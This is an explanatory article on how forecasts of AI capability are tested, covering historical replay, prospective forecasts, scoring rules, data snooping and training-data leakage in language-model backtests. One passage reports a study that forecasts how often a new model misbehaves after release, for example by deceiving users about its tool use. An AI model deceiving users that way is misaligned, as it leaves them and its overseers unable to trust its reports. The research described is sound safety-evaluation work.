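# Testing forecasts of AI capability: historical replay versus predictions made before the results

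## What an AI forecast predicts and how it can be tested

An AI forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, or how they will behave once people use them. Developers use forecasts to decide which safeguards a new model needs before release, and regulators and researchers use them to prepare for abilities that do not exist yet. Most current forecasts concern language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can now also write software and operate other programs. The usual method is to find a pattern in past measurements and extend it. A forecaster can test this method by setting aside some existing measurements and predicting them, or by predicting new measurements before they are made. The two tests differ mainly in what the forecaster could have known about the results.

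Suppose the best model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, is 20 percent in the first year, 30 in the second, 42 in the third and 55 in the fourth. A straight line fits these scores well, and the obvious next step is to extend it to predict the score in year five.

### Four things people forecast

The invented benchmark is an example of the first kind of target, a benchmark score at a date. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores for January 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs faults in real software projects. They predicted 54 percent for models in a simple, uniform set-up and 87 percent for models in the best set-ups available. The gap reflects elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and computing time to get the best performance out of a model. "The score in January 2026" is therefore a complete target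 only if the forecaster states how much elicitation is allowed.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) treats a score as depending on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date of observation. A bigger budget can raise the score of an unchanged model. According to Costa, a dated forecast also needs a stated target, a threshold rule and a progression axis, the quantity along which the forecaster extrapolates. In the invented case the axis is the calendar, but it could also be training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

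When the horizontal axis is compute or model size, the forecast predicts the score of a larger model. The forecaster measures small models, fits a curve to their scores and extends it to a model nobody has trained. Even if the forecast is exactly right about a model a hundred times larger, it doesn't predict when or whether anyone will build that model.

A third kind of forecast predicts how often a model will behave in a certain way after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving the user about its use of a tool. Researchers at Anthropic have extrapolated from small sets of test queries to predict whether a model would produce any undesirable responses to the much larger number of queries it receives in use.

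The last kind of forecast predicts effects in the world, such as whether programmers finish their work sooner or do it better. Costa points to field experiments for these effects, because laboratory scores cannot measure them. A rise from 55 to 66 on the invented benchmark would not show how much time a firm saves.

### What the forecaster could have known

In-sample fit is how closely a model matches the data used to estimate it. A least-squares line, the one with the smallest possible sum of squared gaps, passes the four invented years at 19.2, 30.9, 42.6 and 54.3, within one point of each result. But the forecaster used all four results to choose the line that kept those gaps small, so the gaps are very weak evidence about year five. A cubic curve passes through all four points exactly, and if the forecaster extends it, it rises to 100 in year nine and then falls.

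In a historical replay, or backtest, the forecaster fits the method to earlier results only and scores it on later results that were already available when the method was designed. For example, a line fitted to the scores from the first three years, 20, 30 and 42, predicts 52.7 for year four. The true score is 55, so the replay error is 2.3 points, whereas the line misses the three scores it was fitted to by at most 0.7. Year four is the holdout, meaning data used only for scoring.

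The calculation in this replay doesn't use the 55, but the person who chose a straight line had seen it. If progress had stalled in year four, that person might well have chosen a different curve. This is an example of leakage, in which information about the result reaches the forecast by a route that would not exist in real use. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of replay "pseudo-prospective" and warns that modellers' knowledge of the later data may influence them, even indirectly. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasting by AI, uses "pastcasting" for replays that consist of questions about past events.

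An outcome-blinded forecast closes the most obvious of these routes. The forecaster fixes it before looking at the result, although the result may already exist. For example, the forecaster might submit "66" after the organisers have posted the year-five score but before opening the page. Williams and colleagues did something close to this with the model GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved their method and registered new ones on 20 April, when the model was already in use. By their account, nobody on the team inspected the validation results until 21 April. Only the March forecasts came before the outcome, and the team keeps the two sets separate. Seismologists use a similar design, the delayed prospective test, in which they keep data from after the forecast date out of the model.

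The quality of the blinding depends on what else the forecaster could have learned. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) describes language models predicting the results of experiments in newly posted papers before outside search engines had indexed those papers. The models could search the web, and the researchers discarded any prediction for which the search had retrieved the target paper. *Anticipatory Evaluation* calls this test prospective, but "outcome-blinded" is more exact because the results were already public.

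A prospective forecast is one that the forecaster fixes and records before the result exists, so the result cannot influence it. A line through all four invented years predicts about 66 for year five, and only the result for year five can test that prediction. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), itself a replay, lists what a prospective version would need: timestamps on the model's weights, the prompts, the historical inputs and the forecasts, all before anyone collects the papers to be predicted, and then scoring under a protocol declared beforehand. Without that protocol, a forecaster could wait for the results and then choose the measure that makes the forecast look best.

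Zhang and colleagues call prospective testing the gold standard, but it is slow. An earthquake experiment in Italy opened on 1 August 2009 with eighteen forecasts, each covering five years. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports that, in the meantime, the researchers tested those forecasts against old Italian earthquake records, partly to find the models that consistently failed. This is a sensible use of old data, because a method that cannot predict past events from past data is hardly worth a five-year test. A method that passes may still fail to predict future events.

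### Expanding-window replay

Hiding one year gives only one error, which may be luck, so forecasters get more from a short record by repeating the test. They fit on the first period and score on the second, then add the second to the fit and score on the third, and so on to the end of the data. With the invented benchmark, the first period has to be two years long because one point does not determine a line. A line fitted to years one and two predicts 40 for year three, when the score was 42. A line fitted to years one to three predicts 52.7 for year four, when the score was 55. The four scores therefore give two replay errors, 2.0 and 2.3, and the prediction is too low both times.

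*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the standard terms. The forecast origin is the last known data point, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the target. A rolling-origin evaluation moves the origin forward each round. The forecaster can let the fitting data grow, as here, or keep them at a fixed length by dropping the oldest. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer the growing window, especially for short series, because it uses the whole history. AI records are short, so the same preference applies to AI forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 language models by release date into four groups of about equal size, which gave them three rounds of fitting and scoring.

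Each round must use only the information a forecaster would have had at that origin. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the rolling design is prone to leakage because the test data from one round become fitting data for the next. Both rounds above look only one year ahead, so they provide almost no information about the line's accuracy at four years, by which time it has passed 100 percent.

### New in date, size, task or setting

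So far the holdout has differed from the fitted data only in date. It can also differ in model size, task or setting. Setting means the users, tasks, tools and conditions under which people measure or use a system. For the invented benchmark, a model ten times larger than any in the fit would test the forecast on a new size. A different benchmark, perhaps on legal drafting, would test it on a new task, and the same kind of work inside a firm would test it in a new setting.

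These tests depend on different assumptions. Predicting year five from years one to four assumes that the yearly gain will continue. Predicting performance at the firm assumes that the firm's work resembles the benchmark's, and even a decade of steady yearly gains is no evidence of that. Results on the two kinds of test can differ widely, as in an old handwriting-recognition case retold in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026). In an early competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, the training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with under 1 percent error on held-out samples from the Census workers did substantially worse on the students' samples.

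How new the holdout is therefore doesn't depend on when the forecast was made. "About 66 in year five" is a prospective forecast in which only the date is new. A researcher could also run a historical replay on a new setting, using old records from the firm that were kept out of the fit.

Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a test for the second dimension. A developer submits a model and its evaluation results to a regulator. The regulator designs further evaluations, describes them in detail, prevents the developer from running them, and asks the developer to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task. A developer who is right about half the time has shown little grasp of how the results generalise. The forecast is prospective even if it is made and checked on the same day, because nobody has run the new evaluations beforehand. These can differ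 from the old ones in inputs, tools or the tasks themselves. Chan adds that real use covers a wider range of circumstances than any laboratory can.

### Two meanings of replay

"Replay" also has a meaning largely unrelated to backtesting. In a conversation replay, researchers take the opening of a real past conversation, delete the old model's answer, and have a new model write its own. Williams and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations and measured how often the new answers fell into each category of misbehaviour. They used these rates to forecast the rates after release.

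Conversation replay makes forecasts by giving a new model the inputs from earlier conversations and collecting its new answers. Historical replay instead reuses past results to test forecasts. Forecasts made by conversation replay can therefore be tested with any of the designs above. Williams and colleagues scored the method retrospectively on three earlier releases and with outcome-blinded forecasts on GPT-5.4.

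### Scores, and what to set beside them

The usual measure of forecast error for benchmark scores is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and result. The two replay errors of 2.0 and 2.3 points give an RMSE of 2.2 points. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones with the same total.

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) works badly for rare behaviours. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 responses and the forecast was 15, the gap is only 0.005 percentage points, even though the model misbehaved a third less often than predicted. Multiplicative error instead divides the larger rate by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses the same example, in which forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. The ratio can't be calculated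 when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues replace K cases in N responses by (K + ½)/(N + 1) before dividing.

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as an 80 percent chance that the invented benchmark passes 60 in year five. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. This forecast scores 0.04 if the benchmark passes 60 and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. (Some authors add the squared differences for both outcomes, which doubles every score.) The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores 0.22 if the benchmark passes 60 and 1.61 if it does not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) classes both scores as strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected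 score only by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 80 percent and reports 80 expects a Brier score of 0.16, while reporting 100 raises it to 0.20.

The Brier score and the log score penalize overconfidence differently. A forecaster who is certain and wrong gets a Brier score of 1 and, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out, an infinite log score. This difference matters a great deal for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers an event with a true probability of 0.001. A forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.002, so denying the danger scores better than overstating it threefold. Under the log score, the overstatement scores better. Williams and colleagues used a version of the log score for their formal tests.

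These numbers mean little without a simple forecast to compare them with. Always giving the event just described a probability of zero would earn a Brier score of 0.001 on average, so a score that low does not necessarily show skill. An RMSE of 2.2 also needs a comparison, and the simplest is the persistence baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one.

| Fit on | Target | Result | Straight line | Persistence | Repeat the last gain |
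|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | Year 3 | 42 | 40.0 | 30 | 40 |
| Years 1–3 | Year 4 | 55 | 52.7 | 42 | 54 |
| RMSE | | | 2.2 | 12.5 | 1.6 |

The line easily beats persistence, as almost any rising curve would on a rising series. It loses to the equally simple rule of adding last year's gain again, which predicts 68 for year five. Two rounds are too few to show which method is better, but the loss undermines the claim that fitting a line achieved anything.

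Persistence sometimes does better. Hewamalage and colleagues note that persistence is in theory the best forecast for a random walk, where each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise, and that any method that appears to beat it has been lucky. Thomas and colleagues tested unchanged models on progressively newer questions. Predicting each year's score from the previous year's gave an average error about a third lower than using the mean of all earlier years.

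A method can seem much better than it is if it isn't compared with a baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe a neural network with 13,000 parameters, published in *Nature*, that forecast where aftershocks would strike. Two other researchers later matched its results with a two-parameter model. About a third of the 141 papers on AI earthquake forecasting that Zhang and colleagues surveyed included no baseline.

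## How a replay can overstate accuracy: theory and audits

A method can beat a sensible baseline in a replay and still do worse than that baseline on new results. The forecaster may have tried many methods and chosen one that scored best by luck. The method's designer may have remembered the past results. If the forecaster is a language model, its training data may have included them.

### Choosing the best of several methods

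Suppose a forecaster replays six equally good methods. Each has a true error of 10 points, but the record is short, so the measured errors vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. If this variation is independent and normally distributed, the smallest of the six measured errors will average 10 − 1.27 × 2, or about 7.5. (The smallest of six draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.27.) With 100 methods, the multiplier is 2.51 and the smallest measured error averages about 5. In both cases, the winning method's expected error on new results is still 10.

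Each of the six replays is fair on its own, but reporting the smallest of the six errors as if it were the only result overstates accuracy. The overstatement is smaller when the methods are similar, because they make almost the same mistakes. Recording the forecasts in advance does not remove it. If six methods compete on a public leaderboard and readers look only at the winner, the winner's score is too good for the same reason.

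White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, illustrates the problem with a newsletter fraud. The fraudster tells half of a large group that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, the fraudster drops everyone who received the wrong prediction and splits the rest in half again. If the fraudster starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will have seen ten correct predictions in a row after ten weeks, and some may pay for the eleventh. Every prediction was made before the result, but the ten readers are misled because they cannot see what the other 10,230 people received.

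White calls it "data snooping" when researchers repeatedly use the same data to choose or test a model, and considers it practically unavoidable with time series because there is usually only one history to analyse. Honest researchers can do it too. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, point out that it also happens when several researchers independently try different predictors and only the significant results are published.

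White's remedy, the reality check, compares the winner's lead with the leads that luck alone would give to a winner. The null hypothesis is that even the best method tried is no better than the baseline. To test six AI forecasting methods against persistence, a researcher would do the following:

1. For each period and method, subtract the method's squared error from the baseline's. A positive difference means that the method did better.
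2. Average each method's differences over the n periods, multiply by √n, and keep the largest of the six values. Call it V.
3. Build an artificial history of n periods by drawing at random from the real one, with replacement. Draw short runs of consecutive periods, so that any dependence between neighbouring periods survives, and use the same periods for all six methods.
4. For each method, take the average difference in the artificial history, subtract the average in the real one, and multiply by √n. Keep the largest of the six values.
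5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these largest values that exceed V.

The subtraction in step 4 removes any real advantage, so the artificial values show how big a lead the search would produce if no method had any skill. All methods share the same artificial history, which preserves the similarities between them, so adding a near-copy to the list barely increases that lead.

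White tried it on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. He compared all 3,654 models that use exactly three of 29 technical indicators, over 758 trading days from June 1991 to May 1994. The best model predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7 percent of days, compared with 50.8 percent for the baseline. If White had tested only that model, the p-value would have been 0.0036, which most researchers would regard as strong evidence, but after accounting for the search it was 0.204.

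AI forecasts can rarely be tested on 758 periods. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, had three rounds of fitting and scoring, which can be resampled in only ten different ways if order doesn't matter. The reality check also works only if the researcher includes every method that anyone tried on the data.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, examine whether choosing the method with the best score helps at all. They estimate the probability that a method chosen this way on some of the data scores below the median of all the methods on the rest. To do this, they arrange the results in a table with a row for each period and a column for each method, and divide the rows into an even number of equal blocks. They then select a method on half of the blocks and test it on the other half, in every possible combination. Four blocks give six combinations,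 and sixteen give 12,870.

For each combination, they find the method that wins on the selection half and its rank on the test half, where rank 1 is the worst. They divide that rank by the number of methods plus one to get a relative rank ω, then compute λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)). If the winner among six methods comes second from last on the test half, ω is 2/7 and λ is −0.92. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of combinations with a negative λ.

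Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of prices from a random walk, in which there is nothing to predict, and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules for the most profitable. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) of 1.27. A standard test that didn't account for the search gave a less than 1 percent chance that the rule had no true merit. Their method gave a 55 percent probability of overfitting. They then added a real monthly pattern to a second random series. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13 percent.

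A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. If six growth curves are equally good and all far better than persistence, the reality check should give a small p-value. The probability of backtest overfitting will still be high, perhaps around one half, because choosing among equally good curves gains nothing. Bailey and colleagues warn about this case. They also warn that the estimate is too low if researchers hide some of their trials, and that anyone who uses the statistic to pick a method will overfit to it.

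Variants of a single method count as trials too. A forecaster who fits a line to the last three, five and eight years and reports the best result has run three trials. Inoue and Rossi note in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that repeating a test with different window sizes may amount to data snooping.

### What the designer already knows

Both corrections need a list of the methods tried. A designer who has seen the whole record, like the person who chose a straight line for the invented benchmark, rejects some curves without replaying them, so those curves are never listed. Bailey and colleagues raise the same objection to holdouts in finance, where any experienced researcher knows how the markets behaved in the held-out years.

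The same knowledge can affect the choice of variables. A forecaster in 2020 could have extrapolated scores from model size, training compute or date, without knowing which would continue to predict them. A designer who replays a "2020 forecast" in 2026 has seen how well each one worked.

A replay also favours benchmarks that people kept using, because it needs scores for the whole period. It tends to leave out those that models mastered within months or that researchers abandoned as faulty, although nobody could have known at the start which ones these would be. The remaining series are probably smoother than the ones a real forecaster faces.

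*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar survivorship bias in forecasting questions. Suppose a company shuts down in early 2025. Journalists then write less about it, so people who later compile questions from the news are unlikely to ask about its revenue in the third quarter of that year, even though the question would have been reasonable in 2024 and the correct answer was zero.

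Old data can change as well. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases now contain only the revised figures, so a replay would use numbers that no investor had at the time. Something similar happens in AI when researchers rerun an old model with better tools and replace its original score.

Paleka and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much hindsight can get into a test. They used yes-or-no forecasting questions that other researchers had generated after the events, using language models and news articles. They trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones, without giving it any news. They balanced the answers so that always saying "yes" would score 50 percent. The model scored over 80 percent, almost certainly because the wording gave the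 answers away. One question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where people post questions before the outcome is known, the same approach scored 55 and 59 percent.

### When the forecaster may have read the answer

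A tester can withhold later data when fitting a trend line, but cannot remove knowledge of 2025 from a language model already trained on a large part of the web. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters, compares this to backtesting a human trader, which nobody does because a person who knows the result of the Brexit vote cannot say what they would have done before it. Testers therefore usually test the model only on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data are supposed to end.

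A model's official training cutoff is not fully reliable. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 for the date of that year's meeting between the US and Chinese presidents. It replied that there was no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede it may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Developers can also add newer information after the main training, for instance through data on users' preferences or a chatbot's standing instructions.

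Search tools can also leak later information into a replay. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the pages were old, a newer search engine had ranked them. In another search, a page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. FutureSearch avoids this by saving 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question when it poses the question. In the replay, its forecasting programs can search only those pages.

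A model in a replay can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from the fact that the tester already has it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a tester already has the answer in 2025, it must be no. In one published dataset of forecasting questions, at least 3.8 percent had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10 percent were trivial for the same reason. A tester can prevent this by including only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

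Even a tester who avoids all these problems has less and less material. The usable events lie between a model's knowledge cutoff and the day of the test. Paleka and colleagues show that cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, and developers also replace models sooner. The shorter period contains fewer questions, which makes the scores noisier. It also limits the test to forecasts a few months ahead, which may reveal little about longer ones. According to FutureSearch, going back a year or more would mean using an older generation of models, with a drastic loss of quality. If developers begin to update models continuously, this kind of replay may become impossible.

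### Measuring the leakage

The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. If the model scores better on the earlier questions, the tester suspects that it remembered the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check raises false alarms. They tested five flagship models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an answer, and compared scores on the earlier and later halves of these questions. Four of the five models still failed the check. Relative to a crowd of human forecasters, their Brier scores were up to 0.061 better on the earlier half.

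A model legitimately knows more about the world close to its cutoff, and this knowledge becomes outdated as the questions move away from that date. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this recency effect from leakage, however many questions the tester adds. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, leakage may have improved that score by anything from 0 to 0.85. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a replay is free of leakage.

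They also derive a formula for how much a partial leak distorts the Brier score. Suppose a model would have forecast P without the leak, the outcome is Y (1 or 0), and the leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from P to Y. The Brier score then falls from (P − Y)² to (1 − w)²(P − Y)². For example, if the model would have given 40 percent to something that then happened, a leak with w = ½ moves the forecast to 70 percent and lowers the score from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement a complete leak would produce. If the model would have given 95 percent, even a complete leak would improve the score by only 0.0025. Leakage therefore inflates measured accuracy most on questions with surprising answers, which are also the questions that best distinguish a good forecaster.

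A tester cannot measure leakage from the replay alone. They can look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, assuming that legitimate knowledge fades gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly. Or they can compare the model with a control model that cannot have seen the answers but whose knowledge fades at the same rate. A poorly matched control makes leakage appear where there is none. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched control with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leakage estimate for one model rose to 0.055.

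The researchers tested these methods on leakage they had planted. They trained two copies of one model on 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, including invented news reports that stated the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that the researchers removed the outcomes from the reports for one of them. The benefit of reading the outcomes grew with the number of reports per question, from about 0.01 for a single report to 0.063 for 64, and was close to zero for questions without any reports. The copy that had read the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 at the cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy.

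The average benefit per question was 0.024, less than half the jump. The answer was no in 83 percent of the reports, so the first copy had also learned to lean towards no, which made it do worse on questions after the cutoff. The jump therefore measures the whole effect of the contamination around the cutoff, and a tester cannot correct the score just by subtracting the jump.

Zhang and Stadie then compared four models whose exposure nobody outside their developers knew (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) with two control models that had later cutoffs. They found no significant jump at any of the four models' own cutoffs. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the test could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model, and the jump they had planted was 0.052.

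In a second comparison, Zhang and Stadie did find a jump for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, of 0.078 with a 95 percent interval from 0.057 to 0.124. Their control was a set of forecasts that two earlier models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, had made before the outcomes existed. ForecastBench, the public benchmark that supplied the questions, keeps these forecasts. GPT-5.5 was also one of the four models with a null result in the first comparison, where its jump was 0.034. Zhang and Stadie attribute the smaller figure to attenuation in that design. The detection looks fairly solid, since jumps at dates without a cutoff reached at most 0.048, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. It also depended on having forecasts made before the outcomes, which gave the replay a trustworthy control.

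Leakage can also distort the results that capability forecasts are meant to predict. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, Zhang and Stadie found that the share of problems solved by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped by about nine percentage points at each model's own training cutoff, relative to other models. A trend line fitted to such scores extrapolates some memorisation as well as ability. An audit of the forecaster would not detect this problem, because the leakage is in the tested models' training data.

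### The case for using all the data

Holding data back makes a real relationship harder to detect. If a simple test of an average, at the usual 5 percent significance level, has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect with all the data, it has about a 51 percent chance with half the data. Inoue and Kilian offer this as an explanation for why economists often find that one variable significantly predicts another over the full record but not in the held-out part. Many economists instead conclude that the full-record result was spurious.

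Inoue and Kilian's analysis also finds that a replay gives no special protection against selection. After running an expanding-window replay, a researcher knows how every candidate performed and can go back and try another. If the test ignores this search, both in-sample and out-of-sample tests will find too many false relationships. If it accounts for the search, as White's does, both are reliable in large samples, and in many practical cases the in-sample test is more likely to detect a real relationship. The published version of the paper, Inoue and Kilian (2005), also rejects unmodelled structural change as a plausible reason why in-sample tests find predictability more often.

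Their argument is about whether a predictive relationship exists. They treat choosing the best forecasting model as a separate question, since a model that is wrong in some respects may still be preferable. A real relationship can be so weak, or so hard to estimate, that including it makes forecasts worse. A developer therefore can't use a good in-sample test result to judge how far off next year's forecast is likely to be, and a replay is still useful for that.

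Francis Diebold, co-author of a standard test for comparing the errors of two forecasts, takes a similar position in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015). Diebold and Mariano designed the test to compare forecasts, but much of the later literature used it to compare models through replays. Diebold argues that this wastes data and provides little of the supposed protection against overfitting. For comparing models, Diebold prefers methods that use the full sample, such as information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalize each extra parameter. Diebold still considers replays useful for learning how well different methods predicted in particular historical periods.

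This advice is hard to follow with very short AI records. A cubic curve can pass exactly through all four scores of the invented benchmark, leaving no error. Under the usual formula for normally distributed errors, the reward for a perfect fit is infinite and no finite penalty can offset it, so the criterion would rank the cubic above the straight line. A replay with only two errors is hardly a better basis for choosing. With so few observations, the choice of curve has to rest mainly on reasons from outside the data, such as the fact that a percentage cannot exceed 100.

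Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating it, which means fitting a result that its author already knew. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought that it did, and John Stuart Mill disagreed. Mill's side argues that if two people propose the same line, one before the year-four score and one after it, the line is equally close to the score in both cases. When someone thought of the line seems to be a fact about that person, not about the benchmark.

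Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain why a successful prediction is often stronger evidence for a theory than a fit to data already known. Someone who already has the data can keep adjusting a theory until it fits the noise as well as the pattern. Nobody can fit the noise in results that do not exist yet, so a successful prediction is evidence that the theory is not overfitted. The date of a prediction matters because outsiders usually cannot see how a theory was developed. If they can see that the author took proper precautions against overfitting, prediction may lose its advantage, and a theory fitted to all the data may even be better because it rests on more evidence.

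On this view, a replay falls between prediction and accommodation. In the invented example, the fitted line predicts the year-four score, but the forecaster may have chosen a straight line because it matched that score. A good replay is substantial evidence if the forecaster publishes every method tried and corrects for the search, but it may be little better than in-sample fit if the search is undisclosed. A prospective forecast requires less trust in the forecaster, although readers still need to know how many other forecasts the same person made.

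### When the process changes

Even a clean replay measures accuracy only under past conditions. Suppose that in year five developers find a much better training method and the invented benchmark jumps from 55 to 80. The straight line predicted about 66, so it misses by about 14 points, roughly six times its replay RMSE of 2.2. That RMSE was low because both replay errors came from years of steady progress. Economists call this kind of lasting change in the process that generates the data a structural change or structural break.

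The formal tests depend on the same assumption. White's main results require stationary data, meaning data whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Rising benchmark scores are not stationary, so a researcher would have to assume at least that the differences between the methods' errors are stationary. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts for a structural break only if it occurs within the available record. If the whole record comes from one regime, a strategy may be overfitted to that regime and still pass.

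Some changes are gradual, and a forecaster can partly adapt to them. Thomas and colleagues trained separate small language models on web text from single years. Each model did best on text from nearby years, and performance dropped more when a model trained on older text was tested on newer text than the reverse. Benchmark scores also drift when the model stays the same. GPT-5.6's accuracy fell over time on a test of predicting scientific citations and rose on questions about the news. On LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting a model's score for the next month more than doubled when the latest available score was twelve months old instead of one month old.

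Drift weakens the case for using all the data because old observations may describe a process that no longer exists. A forecaster can fit only recent years, but that leaves fewer observations, and choosing the window adds another opportunity for selection. A sudden break is harder to handle because there are no data on the new process before it happens.

A prospective forecast is also vulnerable to a break. Someone who had published the straight-line forecast before year five would also have missed by 14 points, but the miss would stay on the record. A designer who runs a replay after year five knows about the jump and can choose a curve that bends upwards instead.

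## Replays of past benchmark results

Pimpale and colleagues ran their replay in early 2025 to decide which of six forecasting methods to use for their January 2026 predictions. They took scores for 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table for models whose weights anyone can download. The leaderboard covers six benchmarks: following precise instructions (IFEval), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), reasoning about long stories (MuSR) and two broad sets of hard questions (BBH and MMLU-Pro). The researchers tested every method in three rounds, each time fitting it to earlier models and scoring its forecasts for later ones, with more models included in the fit each round.

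### From release date to score

A one-step method draws an S-shaped curve directly from an input x to the benchmark score:

score = σ(a + b·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The input is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The curve flattens near 0 and 100 percent, so the forecast cannot exceed 100 percent.

A two-step method first draws a straight line from the input to a general measure of capability, M, and then an S-curve from M to the score:

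M = c + d·x
score = σ(k·(M − m))

Here m is the capability at which a model scores 50 percent, and k sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Suppose capability M is 1,200 today and rises by 100 a year, and a benchmark has m = 1,300 and k = 0.02. The forecast score is then 12 percent today, 50 percent in a year and 88 percent in two years.

Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures for M. One was the first principal component of the benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. As in chess, a model's rating rises more when it beats a strong opponent. Combining two inputs with three routes to the score (direct, through the principal component or through Elo)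 gave six methods.

Substituting the first equation of the two-step method into the second gives σ(k(c − m) + kd·x), which is an S-curve in x with two adjustable numbers. A one-step method can therefore produce every curve that a two-step method can, so the advantage must come from the data used to fit those two numbers. Developers release small, weak models alongside large ones, so a direct fit from date to score either includes the weak models, which lower the curve, or drops them and has less data. A two-step fit can still use a weak model released last month to estimate the score that corresponds to a low M.

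For frontier models, the strongest of their time, the root-mean-square error was 0.082 for date through the principal component, 0.095 for date through Elo and 0.125 for date alone, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. The error for compute through Elo was much larger, at 0.197, or almost 20 percentage points. Compute probably predicts poorly because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of it, so a line fitted to older models underestimates newer ones.

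For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the date-through-Elo method, although it had come second in the replay. Calculating a principal component requires scores for every model on the same benchmarks, and the strongest commercial models were missing from the leaderboard, which tests only downloadable models. Chatbot Arena had Elo ratings for most of them. On this evidence, the choice lost little accuracy, since the two methods differed by 1.3 percentage points in a replay with three rounds, a gap that could easily be luck.

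The gap between the date-through-Elo and compute-through-Elo methods is much harder to explain by luck. But none of the six methods is a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, so we can use the errors to rank the methods but not to tell how much any of them improves on that baseline.

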